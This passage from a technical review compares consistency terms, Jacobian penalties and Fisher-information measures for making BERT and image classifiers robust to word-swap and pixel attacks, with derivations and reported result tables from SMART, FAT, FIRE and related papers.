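Jiang, He and colleagues (*SMART*, 2019) adapted the penalty to fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model such as BERT on a particular task. They wanted to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. Their version differs from the original in three ways.

The penalty is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the clean and shifted predictions. If a shift lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class task, the divergence is 0.226 from clean to shifted and 0.311 from shifted to clean, so the penalty is about 0.54. The shifted-to-clean divergence is large when the shifted prediction gives weight to a class that had almost no probability in the clean prediction.

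Each number in the embeddings can shift by at most 0.00001. The search takes one gradient step, in which the largest change is 0.001, and then cuts any change above the limit back to 0.00001. Most numbers whose gradient is more than about a hundredth of the largest therefore move by the same amount, up or down.

SMART also limits how far each training update moves the model. It adds the penalty

$$\mu\, \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_{\tilde\theta}(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

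where $\tilde\theta$ is a moving average of the model's earlier parameters and $\mu = 1$. This is a consistency term too, but it compares two versions of the model on one text instead of two versions of the text. It measures the distance between the predictions, so the parameters can change freely as long as the answers stay similar.

Jiang and colleagues removed each part in turn from a BERT model. In both MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The figures are percentage accuracy on unaltered text.

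| Training | MNLI (393,000 examples) | RTE (2,500 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| SMART without the penalty on shifts | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| SMART without the limit on updates | 85.4 | 71.2 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two parts complement each other. On MNLI the penalty on shifts accounts for most of the gain, but on RTE either part alone gives almost all of it. The two parts therefore seem largely interchangeable as ways to prevent overfitting on small datasets. These figures don't measure robustness, and a later section covers SMART's scores on adversarial benchmarks.

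### Cheng and colleagues' comparison with a Jacobian penalty

In *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested virtual adversarial training, random perturbation training and a Jacobian penalty on BERT-base. They added random noise of length 0.001 to the embedding of each token. Random perturbation training compares the model's predictions with and without this noise, while virtual adversarial training also searches for the direction that changes the predictions most.

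They combined both methods with three measures of difference between the clean prediction $p$ and the shifted prediction $q$:

- The KL divergence, from clean to shifted.
- The squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_k (\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{q_k})^2$.
- The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from the midpoint between them.

The Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon measures are symmetric. For a change in probability from 0.9 to 0.6, they equal 0.130 and 0.063, compared with 0.226 for the KL divergence. As the shifts get smaller, the ratio between the KL, Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon values approaches 4 to 2 to 1. For small shifts, switching measures therefore has much the same effect as changing the penalty's weight.

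The alternative method penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Cheng and colleagues take the Jacobian of the probabilities, not the logits, so the penalty shrinks when the model is confident. They argue that the divergences adapt better to the model's confidence because divergences weight each class by its probability. The next section covers the mathematics.

The experiments used sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2, entailment models trained on MNLI and question-answering models trained on SQuAD, where the model must mark the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Version 2.0 of SQuAD also contains questions that the passage does not answer. The scores for question answering are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the other scores are percentage accuracy. The last two columns show results on unfamiliar kinds of text. The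 SQuAD 2.0 model was tested on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and the SST-2 model was tested on long amateur reviews from IMDB.

| Training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | BioASQ | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 87.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 88.5 | 74.2 | 84.5 | 92.0 | 60.8 | 87.4 |
| Random, KL | 89.3 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 59.2 | 88.7 |
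| Random, Hellinger | 89.7 | 77.6 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 60.0 | 88.7 |
| Random, Jensen-Shannon | 89.8 | 77.5 | 85.4 | 93.5 | 58.3 | 88.3 |
| Virtual adversarial, KL | 89.9 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 93.1 | 60.1 | 86.7 |
| Virtual adversarial, Hellinger | 90.2 | 79.2 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 60.7 | 87.4 |
| Virtual adversarial, Jensen-Shannon | 90.2 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 61.8 | 88.3 |
| Normal, BERT-large | 90.9 | 81.8 | 86.3 | 93.5 | 63.5 | 88.3 |

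On familiar text, virtual adversarial training did best and closed about half of the gap to BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters. The Jacobian penalty made little difference except on SQuAD 2.0, where it lowered F1 by 2.3 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that equal pressure on the whole Jacobian is harmful when some questions have no answer. A weight close to zero should have given roughly the normal score, so even the smallest weight they tried, 0.001, was probably too strong for this task. Yet the same penalty raised the score on BioASQ by 3.7 points, more than any version of random perturbation training did.

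The ranking changes again on IMDB. Random noise improved accuracy with all three measures, while virtual adversarial training with the KL divergence reduced it by a point. The most damaging direction for short professional reviews may not be the one that matters for long amateur reviews like those on IMDB.

### HANS and Adversarial SQuAD

Cheng and colleagues also used two test sets designed to expose shortcuts. In HANS, every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that has learned to treat shared words as evidence of entailment will wrongly judge that the first sentence entails the second. Adversarial SQuAD (in two parts, AddSent and AddOneSent) adds to each passage a distracting sentence that resembles the question and contains a plausible wrong answer.

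| Training | AddSent (F1) | AddOneSent (F1) | HANS (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0 | 64.8 | 58.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 55.5 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Random, KL | 55.2 | 66.4 | 59.9 |
| Random, Hellinger | 57.8 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Random, Jensen-Shannon | 56.0 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| Virtual adversarial, KL | 60.6 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| Virtual adversarial, Hellinger | 60.1 | 69.1 | 63.2 |
| Virtual adversarial, Jensen-Shannon | 58.5 | 67.4 | 64.6 |
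| Normal, BERT-large | 59.3 | 69.1 | 67.9 |

Searching for the worst direction clearly helped here. With the KL divergence, virtual adversarial training raised HANS accuracy by 9.3 points, almost to the level of BERT-large. The Jacobian penalty raised it by 4.2 points, more than random noise did with any of the three measures.

Cheng and colleagues infer that symmetric measures suit ordinary and unfamiliar text, while the KL divergence is better at removing shortcuts. They chose the penalty weights from 1, 4 and 10 based on performance on familiar text. At equal weight, the KL penalty is up to four times as strong as the Jensen-Shannon penalty, so some of the difference may be due to the penalty's strength rather than its symmetry.

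These results provide little evidence about synonym attacks. HANS and Adversarial SQuAD are fixed collections, whereas a synonym attack searches for changes that fool the model under test. The two datasets also test a different skill. Consistency training teaches a model to keep its answer when the embeddings change slightly, but HANS often requires a different answer when the same words are reordered. The comparison is the closest thing to an adversarial test of a plain Jacobian penalty on BERT, but it does not include a word-substitution attack.

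The gains on HANS also depended on having enough labels. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues hid the labels of half the training texts and used those texts only for the consistency term. All rows of the table below except the first show results with half the labels.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, all labels | 92.3 | 87.7 | 84.5 | 58.4 |
| Normal | 91.2 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 51.5 |
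| Random, KL | 91.3 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
| Virtual adversarial, KL | 92.1 | 86.3 | 83.1 | 54.3 |
| Virtual adversarial, Hellinger | 92.4 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 51.8 |
| Virtual adversarial, Jensen-Shannon | 92.2 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 52.6 |

On SST-2 and MNLI, virtual adversarial training with the Hellinger distance made up for almost all the missing labels. On HANS, every model was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign that varied data brings a separate benefit. But the consistency term was still applied to all the texts, and only the labels were missing. A consistency term stabilises whatever rule the model has learned, and with fewer labels that rule may have been to count shared words.

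### Do embedding shifts help against real word swaps?

The main evidence comes from adversarial training on embeddings, which uses the same kind of shift but trains on the correct label. Li and colleagues compared two such methods, PGD-K and FreeLB, with other defences. Both take several gradient steps to find a harmful shift and normally keep it very short. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on AG News for different limits on the length of the shift. Without a defence, accuracy was 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack.

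| Method | Longest shift | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-K | 0.01 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD-K | 0.1 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD-K | 1 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

PGD-K gives almost no protection against TextFooler with the usual limit of 0.01 on the size of the shift, but it more than doubles the undefended accuracy when the limit is ten times as large. Li and colleagues then removed the limit from FreeLB and increased the number of steps. Their version, FreeLB++, reached 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News and raised accuracy on IMDB from 10.3% to 45.3%, without lowering clean accuracy. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, it scored 41.8%, slightly below ordinary FreeLB. Too many steps also reduced accuracy, perhaps because the shifted texts no longer resembled the originals.

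*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which training on shifted embeddings had only a weak effect on robustness. One of them introduced Flooding-X, a defence that keeps the training loss from falling to zero. In that study's tests on IMDB, a multi-step PGD-type method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 24.5% to 26.3%.

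In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) argue that such models had not trained for long enough. Accuracy on clean text levels off after a few epochs (passes through the training set), but robustness keeps improving. Multi-step methods are too slow for long training, since ten steps per text take about two hours per epoch on IMDB with one graphics card.

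Two observations led them to a cheaper method. The shifts found with one step and with many steps had the same sign in more than 90% of their dimensions. The shifts found for the same text in successive epochs agreed in 77% to 97%. Their method, FAT (Fast Adversarial Training), works as follows:

1. Start from a small random shift in which each number moves in the same direction, up or down, as it did for this text in the previous epoch.
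2. Compute the gradient of the labelled loss at this point.
3. Move a distance of 0.2 along the gradient.
4. Train the model to give the correct label on the shifted text.

FAT is adversarial training without a consistency term. It needs two backward passes per text, while a five-step search needs six, so thirty epochs of FAT take about as long as ten epochs of five-step training.

The next table gives BERT's percentage accuracy under TextFooler. PGD-AT is the multi-step method, trained for ten epochs.

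| Dataset | Normal | PGD-AT | Flooding-X | FAT, 10 epochs | FAT, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 70.8 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 37.1 | 62.3 |
| QNLI (sentence pairs) | 5.3 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 48.3 |
| DBPedia | 19.0 | 66.5 | 28.6 | – | 92.0 |

These are large gains for a defence that uses no synonym list, and clean accuracy did not fall on any of the four datasets. FAT also raised accuracy on IMDB from 20.3% to 55.1% under BERT-Attack and from 48.7% to 75.0% under TextBugger, whose edits include misspellings.

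Most of the improvement comes from longer training. After ten epochs, FAT was no better than PGD-AT on AG News and barely better on QNLI. After 30 epochs each, the two methods were almost equally robust on IMDB, but PGD-AT had taken far longer to train. Starting from the previous epoch's direction added only 1.2 to 3.5 points. The paper doesn't report results for an ordinarily trained model after 30 epochs, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the shifts from that of longer training.

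Most of the figures for the rival methods on the first three datasets come from the Flooding-X paper. When Yang and colleagues ran the rivals themselves, with RoBERTa on IMDB, an older embedding-space method called TA-VAT reached 66.8% under TextFooler, compared with 14.5% for normal training and 74.4% for FAT. The older methods were therefore more effective than they had appeared in the earlier tests.

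FAT also did better than ASCC, which searches among mixtures of known synonyms. After about ten hours of training, RoBERTa scored 74.4% with FAT and 51.9% with ASCC. But ASCC's score had risen from 18.3% in the last three hours, so it might have narrowed the gap further with more time. ASCC's synonyms were also not matched to the attacker's in this test.

Results were more mixed for other kinds of attack. GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to search for adversarial texts, reduced a normally trained model's accuracy to 0.4% on both IMDB and AG News. FAT raised this to 46.8% and 26.5%, but on QNLI it scored 42.3%, below Flooding-X at 47.8%. Under MAYA, which also rephrases whole sentences, FAT reached only 8.8% on IMDB, compared with 4.3% for normal training.

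The length of the shifts may explain why the two sides of the dispute reached such different conclusions. BERT-base represents each token by 768 numbers, so SMART's limit allows a shift of at most 0.0003 per token. Cheng and colleagues used noise of 0.001. FAT's step of 0.2 applies to the whole text. Spread evenly over an average IMDB review of 268 words, it would move each word by about 0.012, but the search can concentrate the shift on a few influential words.

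Longer shifts cover more of the distance to a real synonym, which fits the improvement Li and colleagues saw when they relaxed the limit. Virtual adversarial training might not protect a model as well at FAT's radius, because its penalty has no label to correct a wrong prediction and its one-step search can move in the harmless direction. ASCC shows that a KL term can work with larger shifts when the search stays among known synonyms. To test whether it can also work without a synonym list, one would have to replace FAT's labelled loss with a KL term and keep the radius and the number of epochs the same.

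## Fisher information as a measure and penalty of sensitivity

Although virtual adversarial training compares two predictions and a Jacobian penalty differentiates one, they penalise closely related quantities when embedding shifts are small. The Fisher information matrix connects these quantities. Statisticians mostly use this matrix to describe how fast a distribution changes with a model's parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed, and the matrix describes how fast the predicted distribution changes with the input embeddings.

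### From the KL divergence to the matrix

Let $x$ again be all the embeddings of a text joined into one vector, and let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of $\log p_k$ with respect to $x$. The Fisher information matrix with respect to the input is then

$$F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, g_k\, g_k^\top$$

Since $-\log p_k$ is the cross-entropy loss for label $k$, each term contains the gradient the loss would have if $k$ were the correct label. The matrix averages these terms over all labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, so computing it doesn't require knowing which label is correct.

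Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, derive the link to the KL divergence for a small shift $\delta$ as follows:

1. Write the divergence as $\sum_k p_k(x)\,[\log p_k(x) - \log p_k(x + \delta)]$.
2. Approximate the second logarithm by $\log p_k + \delta \cdot \nabla \log p_k + \frac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top (\nabla^2 \log p_k)\, \delta$, where $\nabla^2$ stands for the matrix of second derivatives. The two $\log p_k$ terms cancel.
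3. Add up the first-order terms. Because $p_k \nabla \log p_k = \nabla p_k$, they contain the sum of the gradients of all the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to one, so this sum is zero.
4. Add up the second-order terms. The second derivative of $\log p_k$ is $\nabla^2 p_k / p_k - g_k\, g_k^\top$. After multiplication by $p_k$, the first part again adds up to zero over the classes, and the second part adds up to $-F$.

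The result is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F(x)\, \delta$$

Let $J_p$ be the Jacobian of the probabilities, whose rows are the gradients $\nabla p_k$. Since $\nabla \log p_k = \nabla p_k / p_k$, the matrix can also take the form

$$F = J_p^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(1/p)\, J_p$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(1/p)$ has the values $1/p_k$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

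In the two-class model $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, the gradients of the two log-probabilities are $(1-p)\,w$ and $-p\,w$. The matrix is therefore

$$F = p(1-p)^2\, w w^\top + (1-p)\, p^2\, w w^\top = p(1-p)\, w w^\top$$

Only a shift along $w$ changes the prediction, so $F$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$. If $w$ has length 2, this eigenvalue is 1.0 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.19 at $p = 0.95$.

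### How consistency terms relate to gradient penalties

Suppose a consistency term uses random shifts of length $\epsilon$ with no preferred direction among the $D$ input dimensions. Its average value is then approximately

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2D} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\|\nabla_x p_k\|_2^2}{p_k}$$

Without the division by $p_k$, the sum would be the squared Frobenius norm of $J_p$, the ordinary Jacobian penalty on the probabilities. To second order, a KL consistency term with random noise is therefore a Jacobian penalty that weights each class by $1/p_k$. Virtual adversarial training instead searches for the worst shift, so it penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix.

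Cheng and colleagues prove this relationship for all f-divergences, including the three measures in their experiments. Only a constant factor changes, which is 1 for the KL divergence, 1/2 for the squared Hellinger distance and 1/4 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the three values approach a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1 for small shifts.

The weight $1/p_k$ makes the penalty larger when the same change in probability occurs in a less likely class. A class whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 contributes about 0.005 to the approximate divergence, while one that rises from 0.50 to 0.51 contributes only 0.0001.

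The weights also reduce a weakness of gradient penalties, which can shrink just because the model becomes more confident. The table compares four penalties for the two-class model with $w$ of length 2.

| Quantity penalised | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient of the logit gap | 4 | 4 |
| Largest eigenvalue of $F$ | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Squared gradient of $p$ | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Squared gradient of the loss | 1.0 | 0.01 |

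As the probability $p$ of the correct label rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the Fisher penalty falls by a factor of about 5, the penalty on the probability by 28 and the penalty on the loss by 100. At $p = 0.95$, the loss gradient has length 0.1 for the correct label and 1.9 for the wrong one. Double backpropagation penalises only the gradient for the correct label, while the Fisher penalty adds the squared lengths for both labels, weighted by 0.95 and 0.05. The wrong label contributes 0.18 of the total of 0.19.

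The Fisher penalty can fall even as the logits become more sensitive. For a text with $w \cdot x = 1$, making $w$ five times as long lowers the eigenvalue from 0.79 to 0.66, whereas a penalty on the logit gap would rise 25-fold.

Cheng and colleagues also connect virtual adversarial training to the Jacobian through Pinsker's inequality. The inequality states that the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, squared, is at most twice their KL divergence. For small shifts of length $c$ it gives

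$$c^2\, \|J_p\|_{\mathrm{sp}}^2 \;\approx\; \max_\delta \|J_p\, \delta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \max_\delta \|p(x + \delta) - p(x)\|_1^2 \;\le\; 2 \max_\delta \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\big)$$

Here $\|J_p\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any shift. Virtual adversarial training limits the spectral norm on the left by reducing the KL divergence on the right. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a Jacobian penalty also limits the spectral norm.

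The bound can be loose. In the two-class model at $p = 0.95$, the left side is $0.018\,c^2$ and the right side about $0.19\,c^2$.

### Finding the most damaging small shift

Among all shifts $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$, the product $\delta^\top F \delta$ is largest when $\delta$ points along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. For small $\epsilon$, this shift therefore causes the largest KL divergence, about $\frac{1}{2} \epsilon^2 \lambda_1$.

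For a 100-word review with 300 numbers per word, $F$ has 900 million entries. There is no need to compute them, because $F$ is built from only $K$ gradients. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use a much smaller matrix instead:

1. Compute the gradient of $\log p_k$ for each class, which takes one backward pass per class.
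2. Multiply each gradient by $\sqrt{p_k}$ and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. Then $F = A A^\top$.
3. Form the matrix $M = A^\top A$, which has only $K$ rows and $K$ columns, and find its top eigenvector $v$.
4. Multiply $v$ by $A$ to get the top eigenvector of $F$.

The last step works because $F(Av) = A(A^\top A)v = \lambda_1 (Av)$. In the two-class model at $p = 0.5$, the small matrix is

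$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, in agreement with the result above.

The method is fast for classifiers with few classes. In tests on random matrices, which leave out the backward passes, Zhang and colleagues timed it at 0.0016 seconds for 10 classes and about 30 seconds for 10,000. Power iteration took 1.4 seconds for the larger problem. It repeatedly multiplies an arbitrary starting vector by the matrix and rescales it until the direction settles on the top eigenvector.

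Virtual adversarial training also uses power iteration to find its perturbation. The gradient of $\frac{1}{2} \delta^\top F \delta$ is $F\delta$, so computing the gradient at a tiny random shift multiplies that shift by $F$. With two classes, the result always lies along $w$, so one step finds the exact direction, up to sign. With $K$ classes, $F$ has at most $K - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues, which may be why Miyato and colleagues gained so little from extra steps.

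The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and the formula gives the same divergence for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. In the earlier example of virtual adversarial training, where $w = (4, 3)$ and $p = 0.9$, it gives 0.045 for a shift of 0.2 in either direction. The true values are 0.059 when the shift lowers the model's confidence and 0.035 when the shift raises it.

### Where the approximation fails for whole words

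The gap between the two sides widens as shifts get longer. The next table shows this for the two-class model with $w$ of length 2 and $p = 0.95$, as the text moves straight towards the decision boundary.

| Length of shift | Probability afterwards | KL from the formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.00095 | 0.00101 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.095 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.38 | 1.10 |

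The formula is accurate to within about 6% for a shift of length 0.1. For a shift of length 1, which stands here for a whole-word swap, it gives little more than half the true divergence. At length 2, the predicted class changes and the formula gives about a third of the true divergence. Several short swaps also add up to a long shift. If an attacker changes five words and moves each embedding by 0.5, the joined vector moves by about 1.1.

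For an uncertain prediction with $p = 0.5$, the formula overestimates the divergence produced by a shift of length 1, giving 0.50 instead of 0.43. By eigenvalue, the uncertain text is about five times as sensitive as the confident one, but the true ratio for a shift of this length is about 2.4. The eigenvalue thus makes confident texts look safer from whole-word swaps than they are, and a well-trained classifier is confident on most texts.

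In this example, the logit gap is a linear function of the embeddings, so all the error comes from converting logits into probabilities. In a deep network, the Jacobian also changes from one word to another, which could make the error larger or smaller.

Consistency terms and Jacobian penalties are therefore nearly interchangeable only for shifts as short as those in SMART or in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. A consistency term on an actual word swap uses the true divergence (0.177 in the example) however far apart the words are, so a Fisher penalty at the clean text can't replace it.

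Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to the cube of the shift's length. Halving the shift therefore divides this limit by eight, but the formula's value by only four. On images, they measured errors between 0.00003 and 0.0017 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and concluded that these were negligible. However, they compared the error with the largest eigenvalue, not the divergence, so these figures don't give the relative error. The measurements also have little bearing on word changes, because an attacker can't move a word by such small amounts.

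### Scoring fragile texts

In *Geometry matters*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix to score how fragile a classifier's prediction is on each text. A later version with results on more datasets appeared at a workshop as *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language* (2022). Their derivation leaves out the factor of one half, which doubles the estimated divergence but does not change the ranking of the texts.

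They tested a CNN, an LSTM and FastText, a simple and very fast classifier. The datasets were Yelp restaurant and business reviews, labelled positive or negative, and two collections of news articles, AG News and Sogou News. They examined BERT only on individual examples from IMDB, because computing its eigenvalues took too long. The small matrix described above should make this much faster, since a two-class model then needs at most two backward passes per text.

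In the first experiment, Datta and colleagues repeatedly replaced 10% to 20% of the words in each of 1,000 Yelp reviews with close neighbours in the GloVe embeddings. They compared the eigenvalue with the share of attempts that changed the prediction. In the second, they shifted the embedding of each of 500 reviews along the top eigenvector and searched for the shortest shift that changed the prediction. The table shows the correlations for all three datasets, where 1 or −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

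| Dataset | Model | Eigenvalue and share of successful swaps | Eigenvalue and shortest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | CNN | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Yelp | FastText | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| AG News | CNN | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| AG News | FastText | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| AG News | LSTM | 0.26 | −0.27 |
| Sogou News | CNN | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Sogou News | FastText | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Sogou News | LSTM | 0.31 | −0.21 |

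All the correlations have the expected sign, with high-eigenvalue texts being easier to change with random swaps and needing shorter shifts. But the relationship is weak. A straight line through the data accounts for 14% of the variation between texts when the correlation is 0.38, and 4% when it is 0.21. Even for shifts along the eigenvector, where the theory should work best, the strongest correlation is only −0.41. A curved relationship could be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

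The contrast is much clearer at the extremes. Datta and colleagues sorted the texts by eigenvalue and compared those at the top of the list with those at the bottom, using groups of 200 to 1,200. The approximate shares of random substitutions that led to a wrong answer were:

| Dataset | Highest eigenvalues | Lowest eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 50% | 5% |
| Sogou News | 38% | 0% |
| Yelp | 85% | 10% |

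The preprint likewise reports that accuracy after the substitutions fell below 20% on the fragile texts but was up to 90% on the other group. The score can therefore identify groups of very fragile and very stable texts, but it is unreliable for the many texts in between.

The model's confidence, a simpler score, might work as well as the eigenvalue. Texts with high eigenvalues tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where the model is unsure. In the two-class model with fixed $w$, the eigenvalue depends only on the predicted probability, so ranking texts by eigenvalue is the same as ranking them by confidence. In a deep network the two rankings can differ, but neither version of the paper compares them. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the gradients add anything useful to the probabilities, which the model already computes.

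One mildly positive IMDB review, with an eigenvalue of 5.25, contained both praise and complaints. The CNN changed its answer to negative when "preferred" replaced "favorite", or when another film star's name replaced "Kirsten Dunst". Datta and colleagues found that fragile reviews often mix positive and negative words.

However, a low eigenvalue can also mean that a model fails to respond to changes in meaning. In a negative review with an eigenvalue of 0.0008, Datta and colleagues changed "worst" to "best", "incomprehensible" to "comprehensible" and "poorly" to "exceptionally", among other swaps, and the CNN still classified it as negative. BERT kept its positive label for a review in which "love" had become "hate" and "excellent" had become "terrible". Some of the unchanged text still supported the original labels, but swaps like these should at least make a model less certain. Training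 that only lowers the eigenvalue could make models insensitive to meaningful changes as well as harmless ones, which is another reason to keep the classification loss.

The swaps in the large experiments were random, so the results don't measure accuracy under attack. Datta and colleagues suggest using high-eigenvalue texts to build test sets that change with the model. They also planned to look for word swaps that move the embeddings along the top eigenvector. This search would resemble FGPM, with the eigenvector in place of the loss gradient.

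### Fisher-Rao regularisation

The works cited here use the Fisher matrix only as a diagnostic for text models. None of them trains a text model with an explicit Fisher penalty, so the evidence on training with one comes from images.

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, introduced FIRE, a consistency term for image classifiers. It replaces the KL divergence in TRADES with the square of the Fisher-Rao distance. This is the length of the shortest path from one distribution to another when Fisher information defines the length of each small step. For two predictions $p$ and $q$, it has a simple formula:

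$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \Big( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{p_k\, q_k} \Big)$$

For nearby predictions, the KL divergence is about half the squared Fisher-Rao distance. When the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class task, half the squared distance is 0.263, which lies between the KL divergences in the two directions, 0.226 and 0.311. Unlike the KL divergence, the distance is symmetric. It also never exceeds $\pi$, so one extreme prediction can't dominate a batch.

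Picot and colleagues trained each model five times and measured its accuracy under the AutoAttack collection of attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Dataset | TRADES, clean | FIRE, clean | TRADES, attacked | FIRE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.27 | 99.22 | 94.27 | 94.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.84 | 85.98 | 50.47 | 51.45 |
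| CIFAR-100 | 59.62 | 61.03 | 25.89 | 26.42 |

The gains are small, and the strength of the penalty may explain some of them. TRADES used a weight of 6 and FIRE a weight of 12. For nearby predictions, the squared distance is about twice the KL divergence, so FIRE's penalty was about four times as strong. In the paper's wider comparison on CIFAR-10, another TRADES run reached 84.79% clean accuracy and 52.12% under attack, compared with FIRE's 51.45% under attack. In the first comparison, FIRE trained faster on CIFAR-10, taking 11 hours compared with almost 14 for TRADES.

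A similar penalty has already been used on text. The squared Hellinger distance equals $2 - 2\cos(d/2)$, where $d$ is the Fisher-Rao distance, so the squared Fisher-Rao distance is always between 4 and 5 times as large. For the change from 0.9 to 0.6, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.130 and the squared Fisher-Rao distance is 0.527. The BERT models that Cheng and colleagues trained with the Hellinger distance are therefore close to a text version of FIRE. But they trained those models on tiny embedding shifts and never tested them against a word-substitution attack.

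### The largest eigenvalue as a robustness score for images

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring a whole model's robustness by the largest eigenvalue, averaged over a set of inputs (500 images per test). The measure is appealing because it doesn't depend on the choice of attack. They describe it as a diagnostic tool to use alongside attacks, not instead of them.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for four networks, alongside the success rates of two standard gradient-based attacks, CW and PGD. The networks had trained on adversarial examples from CW. Lower values in every column mean more robustness.

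| Network | Mean largest eigenvalue | CW success (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29 | 55.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55 | 94.81 |

Ranking the networks by eigenvalue correctly places VGG16 as the most robust. It also places ViT-B/16, an image transformer, ahead of ResNet18, but both attacks succeeded more often against ViT-B/16 than against ResNet18. Zhang and colleagues also derived a ranking from the networks' designs alone, in which VGG16 was the second least robust. They note that trained weights and data can change the order.

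A large fall in the eigenvalue doesn't guarantee protection either. Adversarial training with CW cut ResNet18's average eigenvalue from 2.38 to 0.82 and CW's success rate from 93.64% to 29.60%, but PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of the images.

Zhang and colleagues also average the reciprocal of the eigenvalue, so that higher values mean more robustness. This average ranks the four networks in the same order as CW. However, a few very confident predictions can dominate it because their eigenvalues are close to zero. If two images have eigenvalues of 1 and a third has 0.0001, the average reciprocal is 3,334. VGG16's average was 97,686, compared with 125 for ResNet18.

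For models whose gradients are unavailable, Zhang and colleagues estimated the eigenvalue from small random changes to the input. The estimates were roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the values computed from gradients, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never lies close to the top eigenvector.

### Training along the top eigenvector

Wei and colleagues use the top eigenvector to generate training examples. They argue that ordinary attacks often raise the loss without changing the predicted class or the order of the other classes, and that training on such examples leaves weaknesses in place. Their method, SCP (Structured Confidence Perturbation), computes the eigenvector from the small matrix and moves each pixel up or down by 8/255, according to the sign of its entry in the eigenvector. They then train the model on the clean and perturbed images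 with the correct label.

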